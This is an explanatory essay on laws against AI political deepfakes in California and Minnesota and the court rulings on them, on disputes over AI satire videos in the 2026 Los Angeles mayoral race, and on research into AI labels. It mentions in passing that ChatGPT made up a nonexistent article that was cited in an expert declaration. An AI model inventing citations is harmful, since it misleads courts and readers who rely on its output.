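AB 2839 covered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. California's older law on deceptive media covers similar material, but AB 2839 was much harsher. Mendez's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes its terms. Anyone who received the media, not only the candidate shown in it, could sue for damages, even against a person who had only republished it. Satire was legal only with a notice that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in text at least as large as any other in the video. The older law exempts satire without a notice.

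Mendez thought an AI imitation of a politician's voice could be enough to make a parody "appear authentic". On that reading, AB 2839 might have covered the Batman video despite its palace and costumes.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to let residents report deceptive media, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove a prohibited fake within 72 hours if it appeared in the 120 days before an election. They also had to find and remove copies. In some other cases they only had to add a label. The law exempted satire but didn't define it. If AB 2655 had been in force in May 2026, Bass could have reported the Batman video to X, whose staff would have had 36 hours to decide whether it was satire.

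Obviously fantastical videos would have been easy to judge, but for others, Rumble's employees might have had to check what candidates had really said. They review content by hand, and users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day. Alliance Defending Freedom counted at least 866 such candidates in the 2026 elections.

### The rulings in California

Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, while the case continued. Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction* reported that he called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". California did not appeal the injunction.

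The following August, Mendez ruled against the two laws for different reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 generally bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, so California could not punish X or Rumble for deciding wrongly. Mendez therefore did not rule on the platforms' First Amendment claims. California then promised the other challengers not to enforce AB 2655 against any online platform that Section 230 protects.

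Nine days later, Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He found that it regulated speech by topic and viewpoint, since it punished fakes likely to hurt a candidate but not those likely to help one. For example, the law would have allowed a realistic fake of Pratt carrying children out of the Palisades fire but prohibited one of Bass walking past them.

He also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate other voters, so its maker couldn't know whether it was likely to harm her. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody.

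The order formally protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Someone could still have tried to sue Curran or Pratt under AB 2839, but would have had to persuade another court that Mendez was wrong.

California accepted its defeat on AB 2839 but appealed the ruling on AB 2655 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In January 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta asked that court to reinstate the law. His office argued that the law didn't make platforms monitor everything, because they had to act only after a user reported something. X replied that Section 230 protects "all publication decisions", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The law's duty to remove copies also weakens the state's argument, because a platform can't find copies without looking for them.

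The case history kept by Kohls's lawyers listed no decision as of August 2026, and none seems to have been issued by early December. A victory for California would not revive AB 2839 or resolve the First Amendment objections to AB 2655.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota makes sharing some political deepfakes a crime. The law applies for 90 days before an election or a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting begins. The person sharing the deepfake must have reason to know that it is a deepfake and must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. The law has no exemption for satire, but it covers only media "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, so the law almost certainly would not cover the Batman video.

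Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's copy of the Harris parody. They asked for an order blocking the law while the case went on. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges held that Kohls had no standing to sue. They reasoned that the law didn't threaten him because he had labeled his video a parody and no reasonable person would take it as fact. Franson did have standing, since she had shared it without a label. But she had waited sixteen months to ask for the order and had voted for the law herself.

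The same video was lawful when Kohls posted it and arguably criminal when Franson did. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the law concerns how realistic a video is, while Kohls put the word "parody" only in the title. The objection has some force, because a video is easily separated from its title. Musk's followers saw the same video without being told that it was a joke.

The Eighth Circuit declined to reconsider, and it did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. X filed a separate suit in April 2025. On December 2, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed X's Section 230 claim for lack of standing, according to FindLaw, but she did not rule on its First Amendment claim. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint. He argues that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says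 X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The ban remains in force, unlike a similar Hawaii law that a federal judge blocked in January 2026.

### The argument against a ban

The constitutional argument against banning deceptive AI videos of candidates has four premises:

1. Political speech gets the strongest protection, so a law restricting it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
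2. Speech does not lose its protection merely because it is false.
3. Satire does not have to be factually true.
4. Counterspeech, which means answering or correcting a falsehood, is a less restrictive remedy than a ban.

If these are all true, a broad ban fails, because the state has to rely on the milder remedy.

California accepted that its law had to pass strict scrutiny, the demanding test for limits on political speech. Its best argument is that deception does the most damage in elections, and that the Supreme Court has sometimes let states limit speech to protect them. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest, citing the fake Biden robocall as an example of the danger, but he rejected the means. AB 2839 covered most places where people now argue about politics, far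 more than the small area outside a polling place at issue in *Burson*.

The leading case on falsehood is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime. Six justices agreed that the law violated the First Amendment, but no opinion had the support of a majority.

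A state can answer that Alvarez lied about himself and did no obvious harm to anyone in particular, whereas a deepfake uses someone else's face and voice to mislead voters. California argued that such fakes cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Those harms make deepfakes look more like fraud or impersonation, which the law can punish. Mendez answered that AB 2839 didn't require anyone to have been fooled or hurt.

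This seems right about AB 2839, but it doesn't rule out a narrower law. Mendez himself suggested a law against false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting, or one against false statements about when, where or how to vote. Both kinds of speech are more like the robocall than like anything Curran made.

The premise about satire comes mainly from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody of a liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take this as fact, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't collect such damages for a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew the statement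 was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The state objects that *Hustler* protects parody that nobody would believe, while AI can produce parody that people do believe. The creator's intent to joke doesn't help a viewer who hears what sounds like a recording of Harris. Early in the case, California told Mendez that a voter could have thought the parody was real. He agreed that people had mistaken the challengers' videos for authentic ones, but he took this as evidence that the law would punish satire. *Hustler* settles the matter for the Batman video, but not for a parody that many reasonable people would believe.

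The premise about counterspeech is the weakest. The main opinion in *Alvarez* pointed out that the government could publish a list of Medal of Honor recipients, which anyone could check. There is no comparable list for checking whether a mayor really said something. California's expert told Mendez that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert replied that X already had ways to flag false posts, such as the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Mendez held that California had not proved these alternatives would fail.

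That ruling concerned the burden of proof. The existence of either tool does not show that people who saw the fake will see a correction before they vote. A convincing fake released the night before an election could spread as fast as the Batman video did, and counterspeech would come too late.

Ellison tried to prove the same point in Minnesota with two expert declarations. One, on AI deception, was by the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock and cited an article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT, which made up the article, and the judge threw out his declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The mistake doesn't show that Hancock was wrong about how fast deepfakes spread.

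Speed matters much less for Curran's fantasies, which few people would take for real in the first place.

### Required labels

A label restricts speech less than a ban, because the speaker can still publish everything he wanted to. But it makes him say something he didn't choose to say, and the First Amendment limits that too. California wanted Mendez to apply the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures, such as the name of an ad's sponsor. He applied strict scrutiny instead, reasoning that requiring a comedian to add a notice changes the work itself.

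Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke." The notice required by AB 2839 would also have filled the screen on many videos, which he thought effectively banned them. He compared it with a warning covering 20 percent of an advertisement, which an appeals court had found too burdensome.

Labels tend to harm satire most when viewers most need them, because much satire depends on seeming serious. A banner that says "satire" from the first second would spoil the mock Bass commercial. It would do less harm to the Batman video, where the joke is plain from the start, but viewers would learn almost nothing from it.

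That is a reason to make the label small, not to omit it. The *Hustler* parody had a small-print disclaimer that it was not to be taken seriously, and it still gave great offense. Kohls included the word "parody" in his video's title and the video still spread, though much of its audience came through Musk's unlabeled post. A few words in a corner of the picture, like those on the Republican video of Schumer, would stay on most copies and leave the rest of the screen clear.

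Mendez considered removing the size requirement and keeping the rest of the rule. He refused because the remaining rule would have required labels only on satire and candidates' videos of themselves, not on media made to deceive. A small label on every realistic AI imitation of a candidate, comic or not, would avoid that problem. It might still fail, since he would apply strict scrutiny and distrusted any compulsory notice on a joke. The Washington Stand reported that after he announced his ruling on AB 2655, a spokesperson for Newsom said the governor's office still believed in "commonsense labeling requirements".

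AB 502, the 2026 bill that would exempt satire only if it carried a disclosure, would be open to much the same challenge as AB 2839. AB 2355 seems safer because it covers paid advertising by committees, which already have to identify themselves, although Mendez did not rule on that law.

### The Los Angeles videos

Under *Hustler*, the First Amendment clearly protects the Batman and Star Wars videos. That includes the dialogue in which Newsom tells Bass to finish burning down the city, which would be a serious libel if a newspaper reported it as fact. The *Downfall* parody and the animation with the dumpster are at least as well protected. Sonoiki's pilates video would be protected even if it weren't satire, because its invented voters only express political opinions.

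Pratt's fake attack ad against himself is recognizable as parody, but its image of Bass embracing Castro would be harder to defend on its own.

The mock Bass advertisement comes closest to the limits of protected speech, although it also resembles the *Hustler* parody more than the other videos do. Both imitate the format of a real advertisement and put words in a public figure's mouth. But Falwell's confession was printed text and too grotesque to believe, while a viewer might briefly mistake Curran's video for the work of Bass's campaign, and laws against impersonation are meant to prevent that kind of mistake. The fire makes the mistake unlikely enough that the full video should be protected.

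If someone passed off the encampment scene alone as a real Bass commercial, it would lose most of the protection for satire. But Bass might not have a good defamation case, because showing the mayor talking about her accomplishments with encampments nearby is hardly a damaging lie. Mendez thought existing defamation, privacy and copyright laws gave people in Bass's position a remedy, but they might not help her much here. This kind of clip is a better argument for a narrow labeling law than the Batman video is.

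## Objections about violence, contempt and Hollywood jobs

On December 3, 2026, a month after Bass lost the election, an X account devoted to local crime posted a 23-second audio clip in which a voice like hers made harmful remarks about immigrants. Bass called the clip a fake and a "serious threat to public trust", according to *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). If she was right, a label saying the clip was fake would have met much of her complaint, because listeners would have known that she never said those things. A label would not have addressed her complaint in May that the Pratt videos might get someone hurt. Other critics objected to the videos' contempt for women and to their use of a technology that many film workers fear, and those objections don't depend on anyone being fooled either.

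### The risk of violence

Bass told CNN that hateful messages "provoke people who are unstable". When the anchor, Elex Michaelson, asked whether she meant the tomatoes, she said that they "look like blood" and also mentioned the scene in which she and Newsom drown in a reservoir. Mediaite's *Spencer Pratt’s Dem Opponent Claims She’s Scared Over ‘Violent’ Videos* reports the exchange. The scene probably refers to the Pacific Palisades reservoir that was empty for repairs when the fire broke out.

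The tomatoes seem a weak example of violence, since crowds in comedies have thrown them at bad performers for generations. But the Batman video also has more conventional violence. In The Spectator, Travis Aaroe describes Pratt beating up the guards labeled "DSA". The guards are fictional, but the DSA has real members in Los Angeles.

The dialogue in the Star Wars video supports Bass's argument better than either scene she named. A viewer who came to believe that she and Newsom wanted the city to burn would have a much stronger motive to hurt her than one who had watched a food fight.

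Pratt called Bass's worry the funniest thing he had ever heard "from the lady who allowed 12 people to burn alive", though he admitted that he could vet his reposts more carefully. His remark about the deaths doesn't address her worry, because she could be to blame for them and still be in danger from an unstable viewer, if anything more so. In the same interview, Mediaite reported, Pratt said that mounting death threats had led him to buy a gun. He didn't explain the threats there, but he had spent years as what he called a "hated reality star". If they came from people who hated him as a television villain, his own experience supports Bass's worry.

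Townhall (2026), a conservative site, replied that Democrats had refused to confront their own party's rhetoric about Trump, even after a third assassination attempt against him a few weeks earlier. That may be a fair charge of inconsistency, but it depends on Bass's own premise that heated rhetoric can lead to violence.

### Evidence on hostile rhetoric

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe tested something close to this premise before the 2010 midterm elections. In three experiments, two with nationally representative samples, he randomly assigned people to versions of the same political ads that used either mild violent metaphors, such as "fight", or neutral words. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), he reported that the metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

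This fits Bass's claim fairly well, because she was worried about unstable people rather than the average voter. But Kalmoe measured attitudes, and very few people who tell a survey that violence is sometimes justified ever commit any. He also tested words, not pictures of a mayor in a Joker costume. If the result carries over, it applies to much normal campaigning, including the "war" that Pratt declared when he conceded.

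No experiment of this kind could detect the effect that Bass feared most. If a video moved one viewer in ten million to attack someone, a study with a few thousand subjects would find nothing, yet a video with five million viewers would have about a 40 percent chance of provoking an attack. But the same arithmetic applies to any angry message with a large audience. Pratt's filmed Airstream advertisement, which blamed city leaders for the loss of his home, had almost three times as many views as the Batman video, and hardly anyone thinks he should not have run it. To single out the AI videos, Bass would need a reason to think that their content is more likely to provoke violence. The best candidate is the false accusation of arson.

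Politicians who have been attacked online often report the pattern she described. *Ilhan Omar says 'death threats skyrocket' every time Trump attacks her* (Biesecker, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the Minnesota congresswoman's account after a man sprayed her with an unknown substance at a town hall. Jay Vaingankar, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New Jersey, received death threats after the activist Laura Loomer and her supporters attacked him over a campaign video in Hindi, according to New India Abroad's *Vaingankar says Loomer's racist remarks led to threats*. Loomer also helped spread Pratt's material. These are the targets' own accounts, and neither shows how many threats they would have received without the attacks.

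Candidates for mayor get threats even when AI isn't involved. A Queens grand jury indicted a Texas man on 22 counts over messages to Zohran Mamdani during the 2025 race in New York, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Texas man indicted over series of violent threats to Zohran Mamdani*. One message warned Mamdani to "go back to Uganda" before someone shoots him in the head.

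No one has tied any known threat or attack to the Pratt videos. That is somewhat reassuring, but threats often stay private, and the race lasted only a few weeks after the videos appeared.

People have also used generated video to make direct threats. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising* describes a video sent to a Florida judge in 2023 in which a figure who looks and walks like her is hacked and shot to death. The reservoir scene also shows a real official dying, but Curran and the other supporters were addressing voters, whereas the Florida video was sent to the judge herself to frighten her.

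NYU Tandon's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* summarizes a report that urged platforms to stop profiting from content that incites political violence. X was paying Curran for popular films, so the advice would matter here if his videos were incitement, but it would be a stretch to call them that.

### Caricature

Savage pictures of politicians are much older than AI. In 1831 Honoré Daumier drew the French king Louis-Philippe as a giant on a throne, swallowing baskets of coins that the poor carried up a plank to his mouth. The government imprisoned Daumier for the drawing. The video of Newsom eating cake while citizens beg makes the same joke, and few people today would side with the king against Daumier. *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* mentions even earlier complaints, about political pamphlets in the 1600s.

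Aaroe denied that videos like Curran's lower the tone of public life, arguing that traditional political broadcasts are already awful. Cayce Myers, a communication professor at Virginia Tech, told TIME in 2025 that people now had an appetite for political content that earlier generations would have considered distasteful, and that young voters had more of it. This helps explain the videos' success, but it does not show that they are harmless.

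Daumier's king looks like a drawing, while Curran's Newsom has the governor's own face and a copy of his voice. That may make the contempt feel more personal, even to viewers who know the video is invented. Appealing to the tradition of caricature is also awkward, because the tradition includes a lot of bigotry, and an image can belong to it and still be indefensible. Thomas Nast, the most admired American cartoonist of the nineteenth century, drew Irish immigrants as apes. When Trump circulated a video of Barack and Michelle Obama as dancing apes, the California Legislative Black Caucus placed it in a "centuries-old" line of racist propaganda.

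### The charge of racism and misogyny

In the last week of May, Women's March Action announced a press conference against "racist, misogynistic and violent political tactics", which it said Bass's opponents were using in AI imagery and online attacks. Its founder, Emiliana Guereca, said in a statement that the behavior was dangerous for everyone and that people must not normalize it. The group endorsed Bass for mayor, and she introduced Kamala Harris at its abortion rights rally in 2023. Los Angeles Times' *‘Stand up and fight’* (2023) describes the group as the political arm of a foundation that works to increase women's political power.

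The Miami Herald doesn't name a particular video in its account of the announcement, and Pratt is not known to have answered the charge. The group supports Bass, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't disprove them. A simple check is whether the same image would make the same point about a white man.

The Joker, Darth Vader and Thanos mostly pass. All three are male villains, and Curran cast Newsom as an even worse one, the Emperor. The *Downfall* parody passes too. The Joker makeup caused a dispute in 2009, when posters of Obama wearing it appeared around Los Angeles. Some critics considered white face paint on a Black president racist. Defenders pointed out that Vanity Fair had published a drawing of George W. Bush as the Joker the year before.

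Other images are harder to excuse. Raman appears as a puppet, Harris drinks from the bottle, and the fake attack ad that Pratt posted ends with Bass in Fidel Castro's arms. The Castro image has a political basis, since Bass traveled to Cuba as a young activist and called Castro's death a great loss to the Cuban people, but showing them shaking hands would have made the same point. However, sexual innuendo also targeted men in 2026. Sanchez describes an AI video from Senator John Cornyn that put his rival, Ken Paxton, in a "Love Shack" with mistresses.

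A defender of the charge could say that the pictures shouldn't be judged one at a time. In *Online Abuse and US Politics* (Bailey, Jankowicz and Sobieraj), the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj observes that women who enter politics often face a barrage of gendered and racialized attacks. A joke that would be harmless alone can add to that barrage. Pratt's own language made this reading more plausible. He called Karen Bass "Karen Basura" and her supporters "Bassholes", which Michigan Public described as cruel and bully-like. Dan Cassino, a political scientist who studies masculinity, told the broadcaster that such language was aimed at young men online.

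On balance, the charge of misogyny is plausible for a few images but weak for the best-known ones. The evidence of racism in the videos themselves is even weaker.

The most dehumanizing language in the campaign was about homeless people rather than the candidates. Pratt called them "zombies", and in April wrote of "60K open air drug zombies" in a post that Ede-Osifo quotes. The videos show people living on the streets mainly as a menace to mothers and children. If contempt does lead to violence, homeless people seem likelier victims than Bass, who, unlike them, had police protection and a campaign staff to answer for her.

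### Hollywood jobs

Raman objected to the technology itself. "Hollywood jobs are being devastated by AI," she said, and she accused Pratt of promoting the technology that was replacing workers he claimed to care about. She added in the statement to FOX 11 that her own videos came from "working film and television professionals". In early May, Bass's spokesman, Alex Stack, similarly contrasted Pratt's "AI slop" with the mayor's efforts to bring the film industry back.

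The Batman video probably didn't put anyone out of work. Without AI, Curran would probably have made something much smaller or nothing at all, and he and Sonoiki are themselves film and television professionals. Raman has a better point about promotion, because millions of people, including some who commission advertising, saw what one director could do without actors, set builders or a camera crew.

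Whether AI was "devastating" Hollywood employment by then is harder to establish. In late 2023, the consulting firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers for a study commissioned by the Animation Guild and other groups worried about AI. Three-quarters said that generative AI had already helped eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their divisions, and the firm forecast that it would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. Film work in Los Angeles was also shrinking for other reasons. Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, studios ordered fewer shows after the streaming boom, and many productions moved to places with larger tax credits. Raman was right that workers had reason to be afraid, but "devastated by AI" overstates AI's part in the decline.

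The fear that AI was taking film jobs mattered politically whether or not it was justified. Meghan Daum, the columnist who had endorsed Pratt, warned on X that the AI videos would be "repellent to the undecided voters Pratt needs to catch". She told the Los Angeles Times that they could put people off in a town where so many film workers had lost jobs to AI, and that she thought the Airstream advertisement was more effective. She said "That may be true" when others told her that the AI videos were the way to excite people who had never voted.

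Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser and once a Hollywood financier, had a similar worry for a different reason. He found the videos entertaining but thought they could make the race look trivial, and that Pratt was "one inch away from jumping the shark". Neither he nor Daum was an opponent looking for something to criticize. After the primary, Scher (2026), in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop*, treated the result as confirming such doubts.

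Los Angeles Magazine put an AI-made picture on the cover of its June election issue and announced, "The cover is fake. The crisis is real." TheWrap (2026) reported that the magazine drew criticism, as Pratt's supporters did.

### Batman, Star Wars and copyright

Warner Bros. owns Batman and the Joker through DC Comics, and Disney owns Star Wars and Marvel. In February 2026, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of supplying Seedance, the model Curran said he used, with pirated Star Wars and Marvel characters. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, but three months later Curran's Jedi and Darth Vader were circulating on X.

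The satire defense that protects Curran from Bass would be less useful against the studios. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished parody, which has to copy a work to mock it, from satire that borrows a work to mock something else and so needs a further justification for the copying. Curran used Batman to make fun of Bass, which is satire in this sense.

Courts in California have applied this distinction strictly. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder case in the style of *The Cat in the Hat*, because it ridiculed Simpson rather than Dr. Seuss. In 2010 a federal judge in Southern California ruled against Charles DeVore, a Republican Senate candidate who had rewritten two Don Henley songs to attack Barack Obama and Barbara Boxer.

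Curran could answer that by reversing the trial scene from *The Dark Knight Rises*, he also commented on the film. He could also say that nobody would watch a 99-second attack on the mayor instead of buying a ticket to a Batman movie, and market harm matters a lot in these cases. Both arguments are reasonable, but a court could reject either.

Neither studio is known to have acted against the videos. The Batman video was evidently still on X on June 3, when Schneid reported its view count. The studios may have decided that fighting a mayoral candidate's fans would bring the videos more attention, and they have long tolerated a lot of unpaid fan work.

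## Whether labels on AI political videos work

Murphy complained that the Pratt videos had no disclaimer, and Wendy Carrillo wanted the law to require one. Both seem to have assumed that a label would change how people watch. That would require viewers to notice the label, understand it, and judge the video better because of it. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but mostly on realistic fakes, so their results may not apply to obviously unrealistic videos, such as one featuring Batman.

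### Spotting AI video without help

Labels could help because people can't reliably recognize AI video on their own. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people watched real clips and clips from three AI tools, including Google's Veo 3, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 79 percent of the AI clips made by animating a still image, but only 43 percent of those made from written prompts. They also judged film and historical scenes more accurately than nature scenes.

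People also mistake real videos for AI-generated ones. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers judged a mix of real and generated crisis videos, and could answer "uncertain". They took generated videos for real in 34 percent of their judgments, and real videos for generated in 23 percent. The sample was small, but doubt about real videos matters in a city that was arguing about a fire, because someone who doesn't like what real footage of the Palisades shows can dismiss it as AI.

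Neither experiment tested imitations of politicians the viewers already knew. A Los Angeles voter watching a fake video of Newsom can also consider whether he would say such a thing, and that may be a better clue than anything in the picture.

### Noticing the label

Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67 percent. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. The audit didn't cover X, where Curran posted, or Seedance, the model he said he uses.

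Many people miss AI labels on videos. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and his team at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI label. As many as 37 percent didn't recall any notice about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. In 2026, the research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of label on commercial video ads with 900 Americans. Even when a text label stayed on screen throughout, only 49 percent recognized that the ad used AI, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*.

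These participants were watching ads because researchers had asked them to. People scrolling through X on a phone are probably less attentive.

### Understanding the label

A label's wording affects what viewers conclude about a video. Brennen, whose team compared the labels required in Michigan and Florida, told Marketplace that people who saw the Michigan wording assumed somebody had edited the video, not that AI had made it (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarizes research in which people correctly understood "AI generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that the maker intended to mislead.

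California's two laws require different kinds of labels. The label for committees' AI ads mentions artificial intelligence. The older law's label, "This video has been manipulated", sounds like an accusation. If a filmmaker added it to a harmless parody, viewers might think he had been caught deceiving them.

Even a neutrally worded label can mislead, because viewers may take a statement about how something was made as a judgment of whether it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults, confirmed earlier findings that people consider a text less accurate when it has an AI label. The words in the Republican committee's first Talarico video were his own, but a viewer who took "AI-generated" to mean "false" would wrongly conclude that he had never written them.

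### Belief after a warning

The largest experiments on AI labels used still images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI image that had circulated online. The post appeared with or without a label, and participants later rated how far they believed its main claim. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was made with AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

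The plain AI label did not significantly affect whether people said they would share the post. A label on the Batman video might therefore have done little to slow its spread, though survey answers about sharing only roughly predict what people do.

Video may be harder to discount. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a fake video of a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants read a warning that the video was a deepfake before they watched it. All participants then rated the person's guilt and explained their answers.

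In the second experiment, 86.5 percent of participants who got no warning judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1 percent of those who got a specific warning. That was still far more than the 10.4 percent who judged him guilty after seeing a version with the confession drowned out by noise. In the third experiment, the warning cut the share from 87.5 to 56 percent. Half of the warned participants who agreed that the influencer's video was a deepfake still relied on it.

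The official was fictional, so participants knew only what the researchers had told them about him. Some may have treated the video as part of the story, as people do when they decide that a character in a film is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Voters know much more about Karen Bass, so they would have other information to weigh against a fake confession by her.

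A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In the video, a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed higher than among people who never saw the video. The warning accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors in the first experiment, and 6 percent in the second. The politician was again fictional, and participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds, which no social media platform requires.

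People can evidently remember that a video was fake and still let it influence them, so forgetting the label doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people saw labeled clips of Joe Biden, some real and some fake, and later correctly identified 93.8 percent of the fakes.

A warning can also discredit a real video. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told participants that the genuine recording of the official was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty based on the recording fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A politician can therefore benefit from calling a real, incriminating video a deepfake, whether or not Bass's denial in December was honest.

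### The cost to the candidate

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) has tested labels on an ad much closer to the Los Angeles race. Its foundation made two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate from the same script. One used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions, and the other used no AI. Different groups watched each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

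Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval "declined sharply" as soon as viewers saw the label. Viewers paid closer attention to labeled ads and trusted them less, even when the ads contained no AI. Labels in larger type measurably lowered trust, while many viewers missed labels in smaller type. People who knew less about technology were more likely to lose trust.

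The AAPC takes this as evidence against current disclaimer laws. It has an interest in the answer because its members have to put those labels on their ads, and the Campaigns & Elections article omits both the number of participants and the size of the drop. The result for the ad without AI is also weaker evidence against those laws than it sounds, because viewers had no way to know the label was false and responded sensibly to what the researchers told them. The test does show that viewers lose some trust in a labeled ad regardless of what is in it, which would be unfair to a campaign that used AI for something harmless.

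By contrast, MediaScience found that labels didn't lower any of its measures of how well an ad performed. But it tested commercial ads, and shoppers don't have to trust a product the way voters have to trust a candidate. MediaScience also has its own AI video platform, so it had as much interest in finding labels harmless as the consultants had in finding them harmful.

The NYU experiment's results better support the AAPC's position. Brennen's team varied the candidates' party and showed each participant two ads. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," he told Marketplace. In attack ads, the label lowered people's ratings of the attacker but barely changed their ratings of the target. If that result applied in Los Angeles, a label on the Batman video would have hurt Pratt without undoing any damage to Bass. Viewers might not have blamed Pratt for a supporter's film, but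 Meghan Daum expected undecided voters to think the videos came from his campaign.

Eric Wilson, a Republican political technologist, applied the AAPC tests to the Pratt videos in May. He said campaigns had to weigh the benefit of the storytelling against the loss of trust, according to NBC News Clone. Pratt mostly avoided that choice because the videos he reposted generally had no label.

### Videos without a label

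Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI content may start to assume that anything unlabeled is real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each person looked at twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI images, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label.

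The labels made the labeled images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made the unlabeled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much. The benefit outweighs the harm if platforms label most AI content. But if they miss several fakes for every one they label, as Instagram did in the Indicator audit, the small increases in how authentic the missed fakes seem could together outweigh the reduction for the labeled one.

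### One million viewers

These results make it possible to estimate roughly what a label would do for a realistic fake. Suppose a million people watch a convincing video of a mayor confessing to taking a bribe, and they react like the participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment. Without a warning, 875,000 would believe the confession. A warning lowered belief there by 31.5 percentage points, but the researchers put it in front of everyone. If 37 percent of people miss the label, as in the worst NYU result, it reaches 63 percent:

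1,000,000 × 0.63 × 0.315 ≈ 198,000

The label would change the minds of about 198,000 people, and some 677,000 would still believe the confession.

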